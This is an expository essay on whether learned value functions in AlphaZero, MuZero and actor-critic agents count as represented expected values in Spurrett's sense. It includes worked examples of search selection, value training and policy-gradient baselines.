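# Learned value functions in AlphaZero, MuZero and actor-critic agents as represented expected values

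## The hypothesis that agents gain by representing expected values

A learned value function is the part of an artificial agent that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on. It is usually a neural network, or one output of a larger network, and it produces a single number for a situation or an action. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go in 2017, has a learned value function, and so does its successor MuZero, which doesn't need to be given the rules of the game. Actor-critic learners, a large family of methods in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), pair a rule for acting with a value estimate that helps train that rule.

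An agent can behave well without representing expected values. Evolution or training might wire a good response to each situation directly into it, and an observer could still describe its behaviour as if it were weighing its options. In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2018), writing about animals, argued that under certain conditions agents do better when they represent these values internally, and that natural selection will then tend to favour such agents. Programs with value networks have the design he describes, and engineers can remove the value component to see what changes, an experiment nobody can run on an animal's evolutionary history.

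### What preferences are for

Spurrett uses "preference" more narrowly than economists often do. In the tradition of Paul Samuelson, a preference is a pattern in someone's choices, whatever goes on inside the chooser. For Spurrett, a preference is an internal state that the agent produces and processes. It represents, or "tokens", the expected value of a state of the world the agent can detect, an action it can perform, or a pairing of the two. A tokened expected value need not be conscious or represent a goal, and an agent can have preferences over only some of its options.

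The basic claim is that "preferences enable efficient action selection." An action is any functional use of muscles, glands or other effectors, and selection is efficient to the extent that it achieves the agent's goals at low cost. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, a later summary of the version published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 2021, keeps this wording and splits the argument into two parts, that efficient selection is hard and that preferences are one way of coping with the difficulty.

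Choosing between actions is hard because they differ in many ways at once. A trip to a waterhole takes energy and time, and a predator may kill the animal. The trip provides water and perhaps food or a mate. Another trip has different risks and benefits, some with no counterpart in the first. The animal's body also limits which actions it can perform together. Spurrett asks the reader to imagine an animal with a separate appendage for every task, such as drinking, scratching, or putting food in its mouth. It would be enormous, and most of its parts would be idle. Real animals use the same limbs for many tasks, so a dog can't walk on a leg while scratching with it, and each use of the leg rules out others.

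Preferences would help by giving each available action a value that changes with circumstances. Actions that lead to water rank higher when an animal is dehydrated, and defensive actions rank higher when a predator appears. The values have to be in some abstract unit, which Spurrett identifies with utility. Calories wouldn't work as the unit because the scarce resource is sometimes water or time.

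Spurrett claims only that preferences could do this job. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) reviews a stronger argument, which he calls the "How else?" argument. It holds that without a common scale, encoding the trade-offs between even two goods becomes prohibitively complex, and adjusting them when one of the goods changes is a further problem. This is a good reason to look for values in any agent that trades many goods against one another, but it does not prove that nothing else would work. Spurrett's more cautious claim is easier to test because it allows that other designs exist, and the question becomes how well they do.

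His final formulation has several conditions. The agent's capacities must have alternative uses. An automobile airbag has only one use, so the accelerometer that triggers it has no options to compare. Costs and returns must vary. The environment must not be transparent. "Transparent" is the philosopher Kim Sterelny's term for surroundings in which simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the organism. Where one cue determines the right act, a preference may add nothing. Finally, the gains must exceed the costs of building and running the system, and selection must be able to reach the design from its starting point.

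These last two conditions make the hypothesis hard to refute with evidence from animals alone. If a species turns out to lack preferences, a defender can always suppose that they required too many resources or that no evolutionary path led to them. In a machine, anyone with access can measure the parameters and computing time required. Spurrett also expects real preferences to be patchy. An omnivore might rank foods finely but use a much cruder method to switch between foraging and resting, so a value component could help with some of an agent's decisions and be useless for the rest.

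### Designs that do without values

The simplest alternative to representing expected values is a reflex. When hair cells on a cockroach's head detect a gust of air, the cockroach runs. This is usually the right response, because gusts so close to its head often come from predators. Sterelny calls this kind of mechanism a detection system, and its weakness is that other animals can exploit it. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) repeats Sterelny's example of fireflies that fly towards what look like a mate's flashes and find a predator producing them.

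*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Each robot was made of parallel "activity producers", each connected to the world through its own perception and action. In this subsumption architecture, one layer can override another without any part of the robot comparing the worth of what the two would do. Sea slugs have reflexes that work similarly. They eat almost any animal matter they meet, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that inhibits feeding, so their eggs survive without the slug needing to represent them as bad food.

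Brooks held that a robot can consult the world directly and has no need of an internal copy. Critics often took him to reject every kind of representation, but he objected to that reading. A historical study that borrows his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as allowing partial models of the world while ruling out explicit representations of goals. Spurrett replies that consulting the world cannot replace having a preference, because what a preference represents is not out there to observe. An animal can see a watering hole, but it cannot see how much a drink is worth to it now, net of the risk. Representing preferences also need not take much extra machinery. When Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher recorded from monkeys choosing between two targets by moving their eyes, they found that neurons in the circuits preparing each movement fired at rates that varied with the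 juice the monkey could expect from it, so the value was represented in circuits that the movement already required.

Sterelny's own alternative is the most serious, since he proposed it for animals and with evolution in mind. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), he argued that complicated belief-like states evolve because the outside world is full of deceivers, whereas the parts of one body all benefit from accurate signals. Hunger and thirst should therefore be reliable signals, and a built-in ranking of drives can settle most conflicts between them. Spurrett disputes the premise that bodily signals are reliable, since they can be hard to interpret even without deception. Salt receptors respond to sodium already in the body as well as sodium in food, and artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar.

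He also argues that perfect signals would not be enough for an animal to decide what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and it cannot choose among these just by knowing its exact temperature. If it has separate modes for foraging, fighting and resting, it still has to choose among the options within a mode and decide when to leave that mode.

Spurrett's best point is that fixed rankings of needs "leave money on the table", because an animal that follows one can never give up a little of the higher good for a lot of the lower. If thirst always outranks hunger, for example, a slightly thirsty animal will pass up a rich patch of food for a sip of water it could have had an hour later.

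The reply shows that there is a loss but doesn't measure it. Whether the loss outweighs the disadvantages of a preference system depends on the animal and its surroundings, and Spurrett grants that fixed hierarchies will often be good enough. Sterelny allowed that preferences help when the range of available behaviours is large and when needs change. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubted that drives and preferences differ sharply. He pointed out that when two motives call for incompatible actions, the animal can act on only one, whatever its design, and when the actions are compatible it can do both. He seems right about the outcome, but the designs still differ in whether the size of the difference between options affects which one the animal takes.

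### Reward, return, policy, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for these ideas, and an experiment with rats illustrates them with small numbers. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports, A or B. Port A opens the left outcome port 80 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent; port B does the reverse. The rat then has to visit whichever outcome port has opened. During one stretch of trials, the left port gives water on 80 percent of visits and the right port on 20 percent, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable moments.

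The reward is the number the environment gives at each step, here 1 for water and 0 for none. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. In longer tasks, designers often discount later rewards, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. Each trial in the box delivers water at most once, so the return is 1 or 0.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose a rat's policy is to choose port A three times in four and port B otherwise. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy from there. Here V is 0.8 at the left outcome port and 0.2 at the right. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For port A it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and for port B it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.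 The value of the starting position is the average of these two action values, weighted by how often the rat makes each choice, which is 0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.59.

The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) minus V(s), or how much better the action is than what the policy gets on average.

| Choice | Probability under the policy | Action value Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port A | 0.75 | 0.68 | +0.09 |
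| Port B | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.27 |

If the rat always chose A, the value of the starting position would rise to 0.68 and the advantage of A would drop to zero, because the average would now include only A. The two action values would not change, since the rat makes no choices after the first. In chess, the action values would change with the player's strategy, because the value of a move depends on how well the player follows it up.

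The rat does not know the values 0.8 and 0.2, so it has to estimate them. A common method is to shift the estimate a fraction of the way towards each new result. If the fraction is 0.1 and the left port's estimate is 0.8, an unrewarded visit lowers the estimate to 0.72 and a rewarded visit raises it to 0.82. The gap between the result and the estimate is called the prediction error, and much of reinforcement learning consists of ways to use it.

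### Three uses of a value estimate

An agent can use a value estimate to train its policy. If the rat chooses A and gets water, its return of 1 is 0.41 above the expected 0.59, so training makes A more likely. If it gets no water, the difference is −0.59, and training makes A less likely. Over many trials, the differences for A average +0.09, which is A's advantage. After training, the policy can act without the value estimate.

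The agent can also choose directly by value, comparing 0.68 with 0.32 and taking the action with the larger value, either always or just more often. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated learners whose chance of choosing an action was 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is that action's lead in value over the other and β sets how strongly the lead affects the choice. At their setting of β = 2.5, an agent for which A leads by 0.36 chooses A about 71 percent of the time. Such an agent has no separate policy, so deleting the values would leave it with no basis for choosing.

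The remaining use is search. An agent that knows what its actions lead to can estimate the values of situations it has not yet reached and work backwards from them. Miller and colleagues found that their rats did a one-step version of this. The model that best fitted the rats' behaviour learned values only for the outcome ports, and on each trial used them and the 80/20 transition probabilities to calculate the values of A and B. Chess programs look much further ahead, but they use the value at the end of a line of play in the same way.

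An agent can use values to learn without using them to choose actions. Sripada separates value at the time of decision from value during learning, and he classes actor-critic methods wholly under learning, because the critic's estimates shape the policy and the policy alone picks the action. Miller and colleagues found a similar separation in rats. They recorded 477 clusters of neural activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain long associated with expected value. Firing there followed the values of the outcome ports, which the rat was learning about, and only weakly followed the values of the ports it was choosing between. Silencing the region changed the rats' behaviour in the same way that disrupting the use of values in learning changed the behaviour of their model. Disrupting the use of values in choice did not reproduce the change. Finding neurons that correlate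 with value therefore doesn't show that those neurons drive decisions.

### When an internal state counts as an expected value

The hypothesis implies three tests for whether an agent represents an expected value. The agent must have a distinct state for that value, the state must track expected return, and the agent must use it in producing behaviour.

Spurrett is lenient about the requirement of a distinct state. He says that a policy which matches states to actions and ranks the actions is close enough to having preferences, even in a system that never learns. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disagree, and Sripada sets out their example. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each gesture a third of the time, and nobody can work out from those probabilities what any gesture is worth. Similarly, the rat could choose port A with a probability of 0.75 whether both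 ports give a lot of reward or almost none.

Sripada replies that value still plays a role. A policy trained by reward comes to favour actions that maximise expected value, and the cumulative rewards that adjust it during training already provide a single scale for comparing outcomes. He is right about the scale, but an expected value is an estimate that the agent has before the outcome and that can be wrong, whereas an episode's return is the total reward received on one occasion. The hypothesis can be tested only if sampled returns don't count as expected values. Otherwise every agent trained by reward would represent expected values by definition, and no experiment could show that representing them helps.

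It also creates a problem for Spurrett, who treats the capacity for reinforcement learning as a sure sign of preferences. Some reward learning may not require preferences. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, a model that directly adjusted its policy described the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched model that learned values first. This result is enough to show that we can't safely infer values from learning, though nine mice on one conditioning task do not settle how animals learn in general.

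Correlations between a signal and expected value are easy to find and easy to misinterpret. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a standard method for detecting neurons that encode action values to simulated neurons that did encode them, and it identified 42 percent. It also classified as encoding action values 42 percent of simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random and had no connection with the task. Learned values and drifting activity both change slowly, and two slowly changing series often correlate by chance. A signal that encodes the policy can also be mistaken for a value, because a learner comes to prefer actions that lead to reward. When they reanalysed real recordings from the basal ganglia with a method that drift does not mislead, they did not find the action-value signals that earlier work had reported there. A later paper, *Robust and distributed neural representation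 of action values*, did find such signals in several brain areas, although most of the neurons concerned also carried state value or policy. Artificial networks are easier to test, because an experimenter can play a position out many times and compare the average result with the network's estimate, and can also look for positions where the value and the policy's preference diverge.

Even an accurate value estimate is unused if nothing else in the agent reads it. Showing that an estimate is used requires silencing or changing the state that carries it and observing what the agent does differently. A value that matters only during training still counts as used, because it helped produce the behaviour by shaping the policy, but this doesn't show that the finished agent uses it. Designers label one output of a network "value" and train it to predict returns, so the design itself settles much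 of this for that output. Researchers have to inspect the network to establish what forms inside it.

### The hypothesis applied to machines

Spurrett already uses reinforcement learning to support the hypothesis. Some learners have no model of the world and still come close to optimal behaviour on some problems. He treats them as a kind of existence proof that preferences can benefit an agent before anything like belief has evolved. He cautions that a chess learner is given the position of every piece and never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight, and that most reinforcement learning systems have no body to coordinate.

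Board games also leave out much of what made selection hard for the animal at the waterhole. Chess has a single reward, the result, so the agent does not have to compare food, water and danger on a common scale. It can still make only one move per turn, the look of a position seldom determines the right move, and the consequences arrive many moves later. If a value component helps under those conditions, the benefit comes from anticipating a distant result, which does not directly support the argument from many competing needs. If it does not help on a task where every response is scored immediately, that is little evidence against the hypothesis, because several of Spurrett's conditions do not hold there.

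Researchers can then investigate two questions in artificial agents. The first is on which tasks the value component improves results enough to justify the computing needed to train and run it. The second is whether a policy trained without one, for instance by evolutionary search or from sampled returns alone, does as well with similar data and computing. Either answer alone can mislead, because an agent trained with a value estimate may fail without it, even if a different agent that never had one may perform as well as the intact original.

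## How AlphaZero and MuZero compute and use values

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a learned value function with search. The search works through possible moves and replies, and the value function scores the positions where the search stops. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this combination of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also finds it in Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Human experts designed most of Deep Blue's evaluation function, while AlphaZero learns its own from the results of its games.

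### Learned evaluation before AlphaZero

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that adjusted its own scoring formula. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. A program that could look ahead to the end of the game would only have to check whether it had lost. Samuel's program could look only a few moves ahead, so it scored the positions it reached by adding up features such as the advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a weight.

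Samuel's checkers program learned by comparing a position's score with the score its search produced one move later and adjusting its weights to bring the two closer. Training an estimate on later estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. Samuel recognized that a perfect score of this kind would be equivalent to always looking ahead to the end of the game. He did not let the program alter the term for piece advantage, because if that term had taken the wrong sign, the program would have learned to give its pieces away. Its scores therefore depended on a proxy for winning that Samuel had chosen, and were not quite expected results.

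*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that used a neural network to estimate how a game would end, counting a gammon, which wins double the stake, separately from an ordinary win. After each move, training shifted the network's previous estimate towards its new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the estimate towards the actual result. The program had no separate policy. It scored the position after every legal move and chose the move with the highest expected outcome. A later version, which also searched a little way ahead, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

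Tesauro noticed that the network chose moves well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, a larger error than choosing between good moves often allows. His explanation was that the candidate positions are very similar, since they all arise from small changes to the same position, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. An agent that uses values only to choose therefore needs the differences between its options' values to be accurate, but the values themselves can be some way off.

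Go was harder for programs because it has more moves per turn and nobody had written a good evaluation function for it. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoided the need for one by playing positions out at random to the end and averaging the results. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method took Go programs from average amateur to advanced amateur level. The next jump came with AlphaGo, which used value networks to evaluate positions and policy networks to select moves (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). It beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

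### A network with two outputs

AlphaZero combined AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks into one and, unlike AlphaGo, did not learn from human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules of each game. The network takes the board position as input and produces two outputs. The policy output is a probability for each move. In chess it covers 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value output v is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

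AlphaZero uses its policy and value outputs to guide a search instead of picking a move from them directly. During training, it runs 800 simulations before each move, and each one adds a position to a tree of possible continuations. For every move in the tree, it records how many simulations have taken the move, the average value of the positions they reached, and the probability that the policy output assigned to the move.

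### The selection rule

A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree. At each position on the way, it takes the move with the highest score, which Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, write in this form:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far below the move, and P is the policy prior, the probability that the policy output assigns to the move. N counts the simulations that have passed through the position, n counts those that took this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the prior matters. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as more simulations take the move.

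Suppose a position has two moves, with c = 1 and N = 4, so that √N is 2.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Visits n | 3 | 1 |
| Average value Q | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Bonus | 0.7 × 2 / 4 = 0.35 | 0.3 × 2 / 2 = 0.30 |
| Score | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Score with values set to zero | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The policy strongly prefers A, but the positions below A have received low values and the one below B has received a high value, so the next simulation takes B. If the values were set to zero, only the bonus would remain and the simulation would take A.

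After taking B, the simulation applies the same rule to the opponent's replies and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. AlphaZero adds that position to the tree (the expansion step) and runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies the priors for the moves from that position. The value output is the leaf evaluation, which the program passes back up the path, updating each move's visit count and average value. It reverses the sign at alternate levels because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

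Suppose the new position is worth −0.6 to the player choosing between A and B. B now has two visits, and its average falls from 0.4 to −0.1. With N at 5, A scores about 0.19 and B about 0.12, so this one poor evaluation sends the next simulation back to A. The search will try B again as A's bonus shrinks.

Older chess programs used minimax instead of averaging. Minimax gives a position the value of its best continuation, assuming each side plays its best move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better. If a network rates four moves at 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.6 when all four are worth exactly 0, minimax gives the position a value of 0.6, the largest error of the four, whereas averaging gives 0.1. Averaging also mixes bad moves in with good ones, but the selection rule reduces this problem by sending most simulations to the better moves.

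### From visit counts to a move

After its simulations finish, AlphaZero uses visit counts to choose a move. In matches it plays the most-visited move. In training it samples moves in proportion to their counts, at least early in the game, so that its games vary. A move can have a high average value after one or two visits because the network overestimated a position. It can collect hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper, or if its prior was very high.

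AlphaZero therefore contains two kinds of expected value. The network's v is a state value, which it can compute for any position. Q is an action value that the program builds during a single search. Both pass the tests for a tokened expected value, since each is a distinct state, estimates a return and affects what the program does. TD-Gammon would have taken the move with the largest Q, but AlphaZero uses values to guide its search and chooses its move from the search's results. The exception is resignation, which it decided directly by value. In its matches, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 percent.

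### How training sets the values

AlphaZero learns from games against itself, starting with random network weights. At the end of each game, the program labels every position with the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1 for the player to move. It also stores the visit counts from each search, converted to a probability distribution π. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

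where p is the policy output and θ stands for the network's weights. The last term discourages large weights, and its c is a different constant from the one in the selection rule.

Training v to minimize squared error makes it an expected value. If AlphaZero wins 60 percent of its games from a type of position, draws 20 percent and loses 20 percent, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean result, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The middle term of the loss is smallest when the policy output equals the distribution of visits. If 90 percent of simulations took a move to which the policy had given a probability of 30 percent, training raises that probability.

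This loss trains the policy only to match the search's visit counts. Values affect the policy through the search that produces those counts. They also affect it because the policy and value outputs share most of a network, so what the network learns for predicting results can also help it predict moves. The loss does not use v to measure whether a move was better than expected, which is how actor-critic methods use a critic.

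### What the value does and does not estimate

The results come from AlphaZero's games against itself, so v estimates how the game will end if AlphaZero plays both sides from the current position. Because AlphaZero uses search in those games, v estimates the expected return of the network and search together, which form a much stronger player than the policy output alone.

With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so its true value is +1, 0 or −1. An estimate of 0.3 reflects that AlphaZero makes mistakes and does not always get the same result. During training, the program deliberately adds mistakes by mixing random noise into the priors at the start of each search and sampling some of its moves. Otherwise, it would see too few kinds of position. Trudeau and Bowling point out that, because of these added mistakes, the game results may be inaccurate estimates of the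 positions' values.

v estimates the result when AlphaZero plays itself, so a trap that would fool most human players adds nothing to v if AlphaZero always sees it coming. v also doesn't measure risk. It is 0 both in a dead drawn endgame and in a position that AlphaZero wins half the time and loses half the time. Since z records only who won, a Go position that leads to a win by half a point has the same value as one that leads to a win by a large margin.

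AlphaZero's network learned to value extra pieces because positions with more pieces tended to lead to wins, whereas Samuel had to build the importance of piece advantage into his program. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the network's value output from concepts that human players use. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only much later.

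### Why a leaf value saves work

If each position offers b moves, looking d moves ahead produces bᵈ positions, counting each side's move separately. Świechowski and colleagues put b at about 35 for chess and 180 for Go. Four moves ahead, chess has about 1.5 million continuations and Go about a billion. Ten moves ahead, chess has almost 3 × 10¹⁵, and games last far longer than ten moves.

In its chess matches, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute per move, so it could examine about 4.8 million positions before each move. If it had tried every legal move at each position, it could have looked only four moves ahead. The value output lets it stop at any position and still estimate how the game will end, so one run of the network replaces a search of the whole subtree below that position.

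The prior also saves work by reducing the number of moves worth trying. If the search could consider only three moves in each position, the last level of a tree 14 moves deep would contain 4.8 million positions. This narrows the search but doesn't shorten it, so even with a perfect prior, a program would need values to judge a line that stopped before the end of the game.

Without a learned value, a program can evaluate a position by playing it out to the end. Early Monte Carlo tree search did this with random moves, which takes little computation per move but gives noisy results. Backgammon experts of Tesauro's time had a program finish the game thousands of times from each candidate position, and analysing one decision this way usually took several hours of computing. A value network learns in advance, from finished games, what similar positions lead to, so it can evaluate a new position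 during play in a fraction of a second.

Silver and colleagues trained the chess version of AlphaZero in advance on 44 million games. Training took nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating the games and 64 more training the network. Few agents could do this much computation for a single decision, but it is worthwhile when the same estimates are used in millions of later decisions.

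AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none, although Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero. Stockfish also had an evaluation function, made from handcrafted features with tuned weights. Because the programs differed in both how they evaluated positions and how they searched, the result doesn't show how much the learned values contributed. Nor does it show how a program would do with no evaluation at all.

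### Search as policy improvement

The search gives AlphaZero a better policy than the one it started with. If further simulations leave the average values of moves A and B at −0.2 and +0.4, the selection rule will have sent about 32 of 800 simulations to A and 768 to B. The search therefore gives A a probability of 4 percent, down from the policy's original 70 percent. Training moves the policy towards the new probabilities, so the next search in a similar position starts with a better prior and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions between moves. The program plays better as a result, and the value output, which is trained on the results of its games, comes to predict the stronger player's results. Alternating between improving the policy and re-estimating its values is known as policy iteration.

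Without values, the search would not improve on the prior. If every value is zero, the rule always picks the move with the largest P/(1 + n). When A has six visits and B has two, these ratios are equal, at 0.7/7 and 0.3/3, and from then on the visit counts stay close to 70 and 30 percent however long the search runs. The search therefore returns the prior, and a policy trained on the result learns nothing. The only new information would come from simulations that reach the end of a game, where AlphaZero uses the real result instead of the network's estimate, but in most chess positions very few simulations get that far.

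Inaccurate values could make the policy worse. If B's +0.4 were a mistake and A were the better move, the same 800 simulations would train the policy to play B. Trudeau and Bowling state that search improves the policy as long as the values it uses are sufficiently accurate under the current policy. The values have to be accurate at the positions the search reaches, many of which never occur in AlphaZero's games. To reject a blunder, the search has to evaluate the position that follows, but a strong player rarely reaches such positions and so has few results to learn from.

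An error that adds the same amount to the values of all the moves already tried in a position leaves their order unchanged, so Tesauro's point about relative accuracy applies here too. An overrated move attracts simulations, which explore the positions below it and will usually reveal the mistake if the values there are more accurate. An underrated move gets few simulations, so the mistake can last. The bonus term is the main protection against this, provided the policy gave the move a reasonable prior.

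AlphaZero's training makes accurate values hard to learn. The program gets a new policy target from each search but only one independent result from each game, which it attaches to every position in that game. Games also start from the opening position, so training covers a less varied set of late positions. Trudeau and Bowling modified the algorithm to start many games from positions it had stored. In Connect Four, this more than doubled the number of finished games per training step, from 147 to over 323.

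Trudeau and Bowling tested the change by having trained networks predict the results of games played from positions that had come up in search. On 9×9 Go, the average squared error was 0.244 for standard AlphaZero and between 0.165 and 0.179 for the four modified versions. The modified versions also won 64 to 67 percent of their final games against the standard one, so the versions with more accurate values played better, as the condition predicts. The modification also changed which positions the policy trained on and, in some versions, how much the program explored, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the values. They say only that more accurate values might be the reason.

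### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to compute the position each move leads to. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, instead learns a model made of three functions. The first turns recent observations, such as a board or the last frames of a video game, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. MuZero then searches much as AlphaZero does, but over hidden states instead of positions.

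MuZero's training takes a stretch of a real game, runs the model through five of the actions that the program actually took, and compares its predictions at each step with three targets: the reward that followed, the search's distribution over actions, and a value target. The model never has to reconstruct the screen or the board, so its hidden state need not record where the pieces are. It keeps a fact about the world only if the fact helps to predict rewards, values or policies. Value predictions therefore help to determine what the model contains, whereas most accounts of planning start with a model of the world and then evaluate its states.

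Video games also need a different value target. A game on the Atari console can last 30 minutes and give points throughout, so MuZero does not wait for the end. It adds up the next n rewards and then uses the value that its search computed at that point:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Here u₁ to uₙ are the rewards, γ is the discount and ν is the search's value estimate n steps later. Suppose n is 3, γ is 0.9, the rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and ν is 5. The target is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 5, or about 6.27, and more than half of it comes from the estimate ν. Schrittwieser and colleagues used ten steps and a discount of 0.997, but for board games they kept the final result as the target. Like Samuel's program, MuZero trains a quick evaluation to match the result of a later search, but its targets also include real rewards.

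During backup, MuZero likewise passes back the predicted rewards along the path plus the discounted value of the leaf. Atari scores can reach the hundreds of thousands, and a Q of that size would outweigh the prior in the selection rule. MuZero therefore rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set new records for the average and median score across 57 Atari games. It relies on its value output even more than AlphaZero does. When a simulation reaches checkmate, AlphaZero uses the actual result, but MuZero's search has no rules for detecting the end of a game. The search can continue past that point, so the network has to learn to keep predicting the same result there. In board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues also left out the reward prediction, because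 there are no rewards before the end. The result of a game therefore enters MuZero's training only through the value target. This doesn't settle whether another design could learn the same games from results without estimating values.

An agent can only learn values from rewards it has found. MuZero scored 0 in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a human score of 4,753, probably because the first points come only after a long series of correct actions. A program that never earns a point trains its value output on targets close to zero, so its search, like the search between A and B with the values removed, has little besides the prior to guide it.

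## How critics work in actor-critic learning

AlphaZero improves its policy by training it to match the results of its own search. An actor-critic learner instead changes its policy (the actor) directly in response to rewards, without needing search, and uses a learned value estimate (the critic) to work out how much credit each action deserves. A policy can also learn from rewards without a value estimate, and comparing actor-critic learning with this simpler method shows what the critic adds.

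### The policy gradient

Let θ be the numbers that define a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J(θ) be the policy's average return. The policy gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Murphy (2024) derives it in a few steps in *Reinforcement Learning*, and the steps are simplest without discounting.

Each possible episode τ has a probability p(τ) and a return R(τ), and J is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all of them. Changing θ makes some episodes more likely and others less likely, but it does not change the return of any particular episode. So

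∇J = Σ ∇p(τ) R(τ)

No agent can run every possible episode, so it needs a formula that it can estimate from a sample. Because ∇p equals p∇log p, the sum is also an average over the episodes the policy produces:

∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms then drop out because they do not depend on θ. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing how the environment works. An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, so those rewards contribute only noise and the formula can omit them. This leaves

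∇J = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and Gₜ is the return from that step onwards. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, applies the formula directly. It runs an episode and then makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it.

REINFORCE uses only sampled returns, so it represents no expected values. Its weakness is that its updates are noisy. If all returns are positive, it makes every action it tries more likely, including poor ones. Good actions become more likely than poor ones only because they get larger increases on average, and it can take a great many episodes for this difference to have a clear effect.

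### Subtracting a baseline

The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a number b(s), called a baseline, from the return. The baseline can differ from state to state but must not depend on the action. Its average contribution to the gradient in a state is

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. A constant baseline added to every action's credit therefore cancels out in the average update, even if it doesn't accurately estimate anything.

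The rat in the two-port task illustrates how a baseline affects the variance. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and it chooses port A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When that probability is 0.75, ∇log π is 0.25 for A and −0.75 for B. The change in θ after each kind of trial is this gradient multiplied by the return, or by the return minus the baseline of 0.59 (the value of the starting position). A positive change makes A more likely.

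| Trial | Probability | Change with no baseline | Change with baseline 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, water | 0.51 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| A, no water | 0.24 | 0 | −0.15 |
| B, water | 0.08 | −0.75 | −0.31 |
| B, no water | 0.17 | 0 | +0.44 |
| Average | | +0.0675 | +0.0675 |
| Variance | | 0.072 | 0.047 |

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged and reduces its variance by about a third. It also lets the rat learn from trials that give no water, because an unrewarded visit to B now counts as evidence in favour of A.

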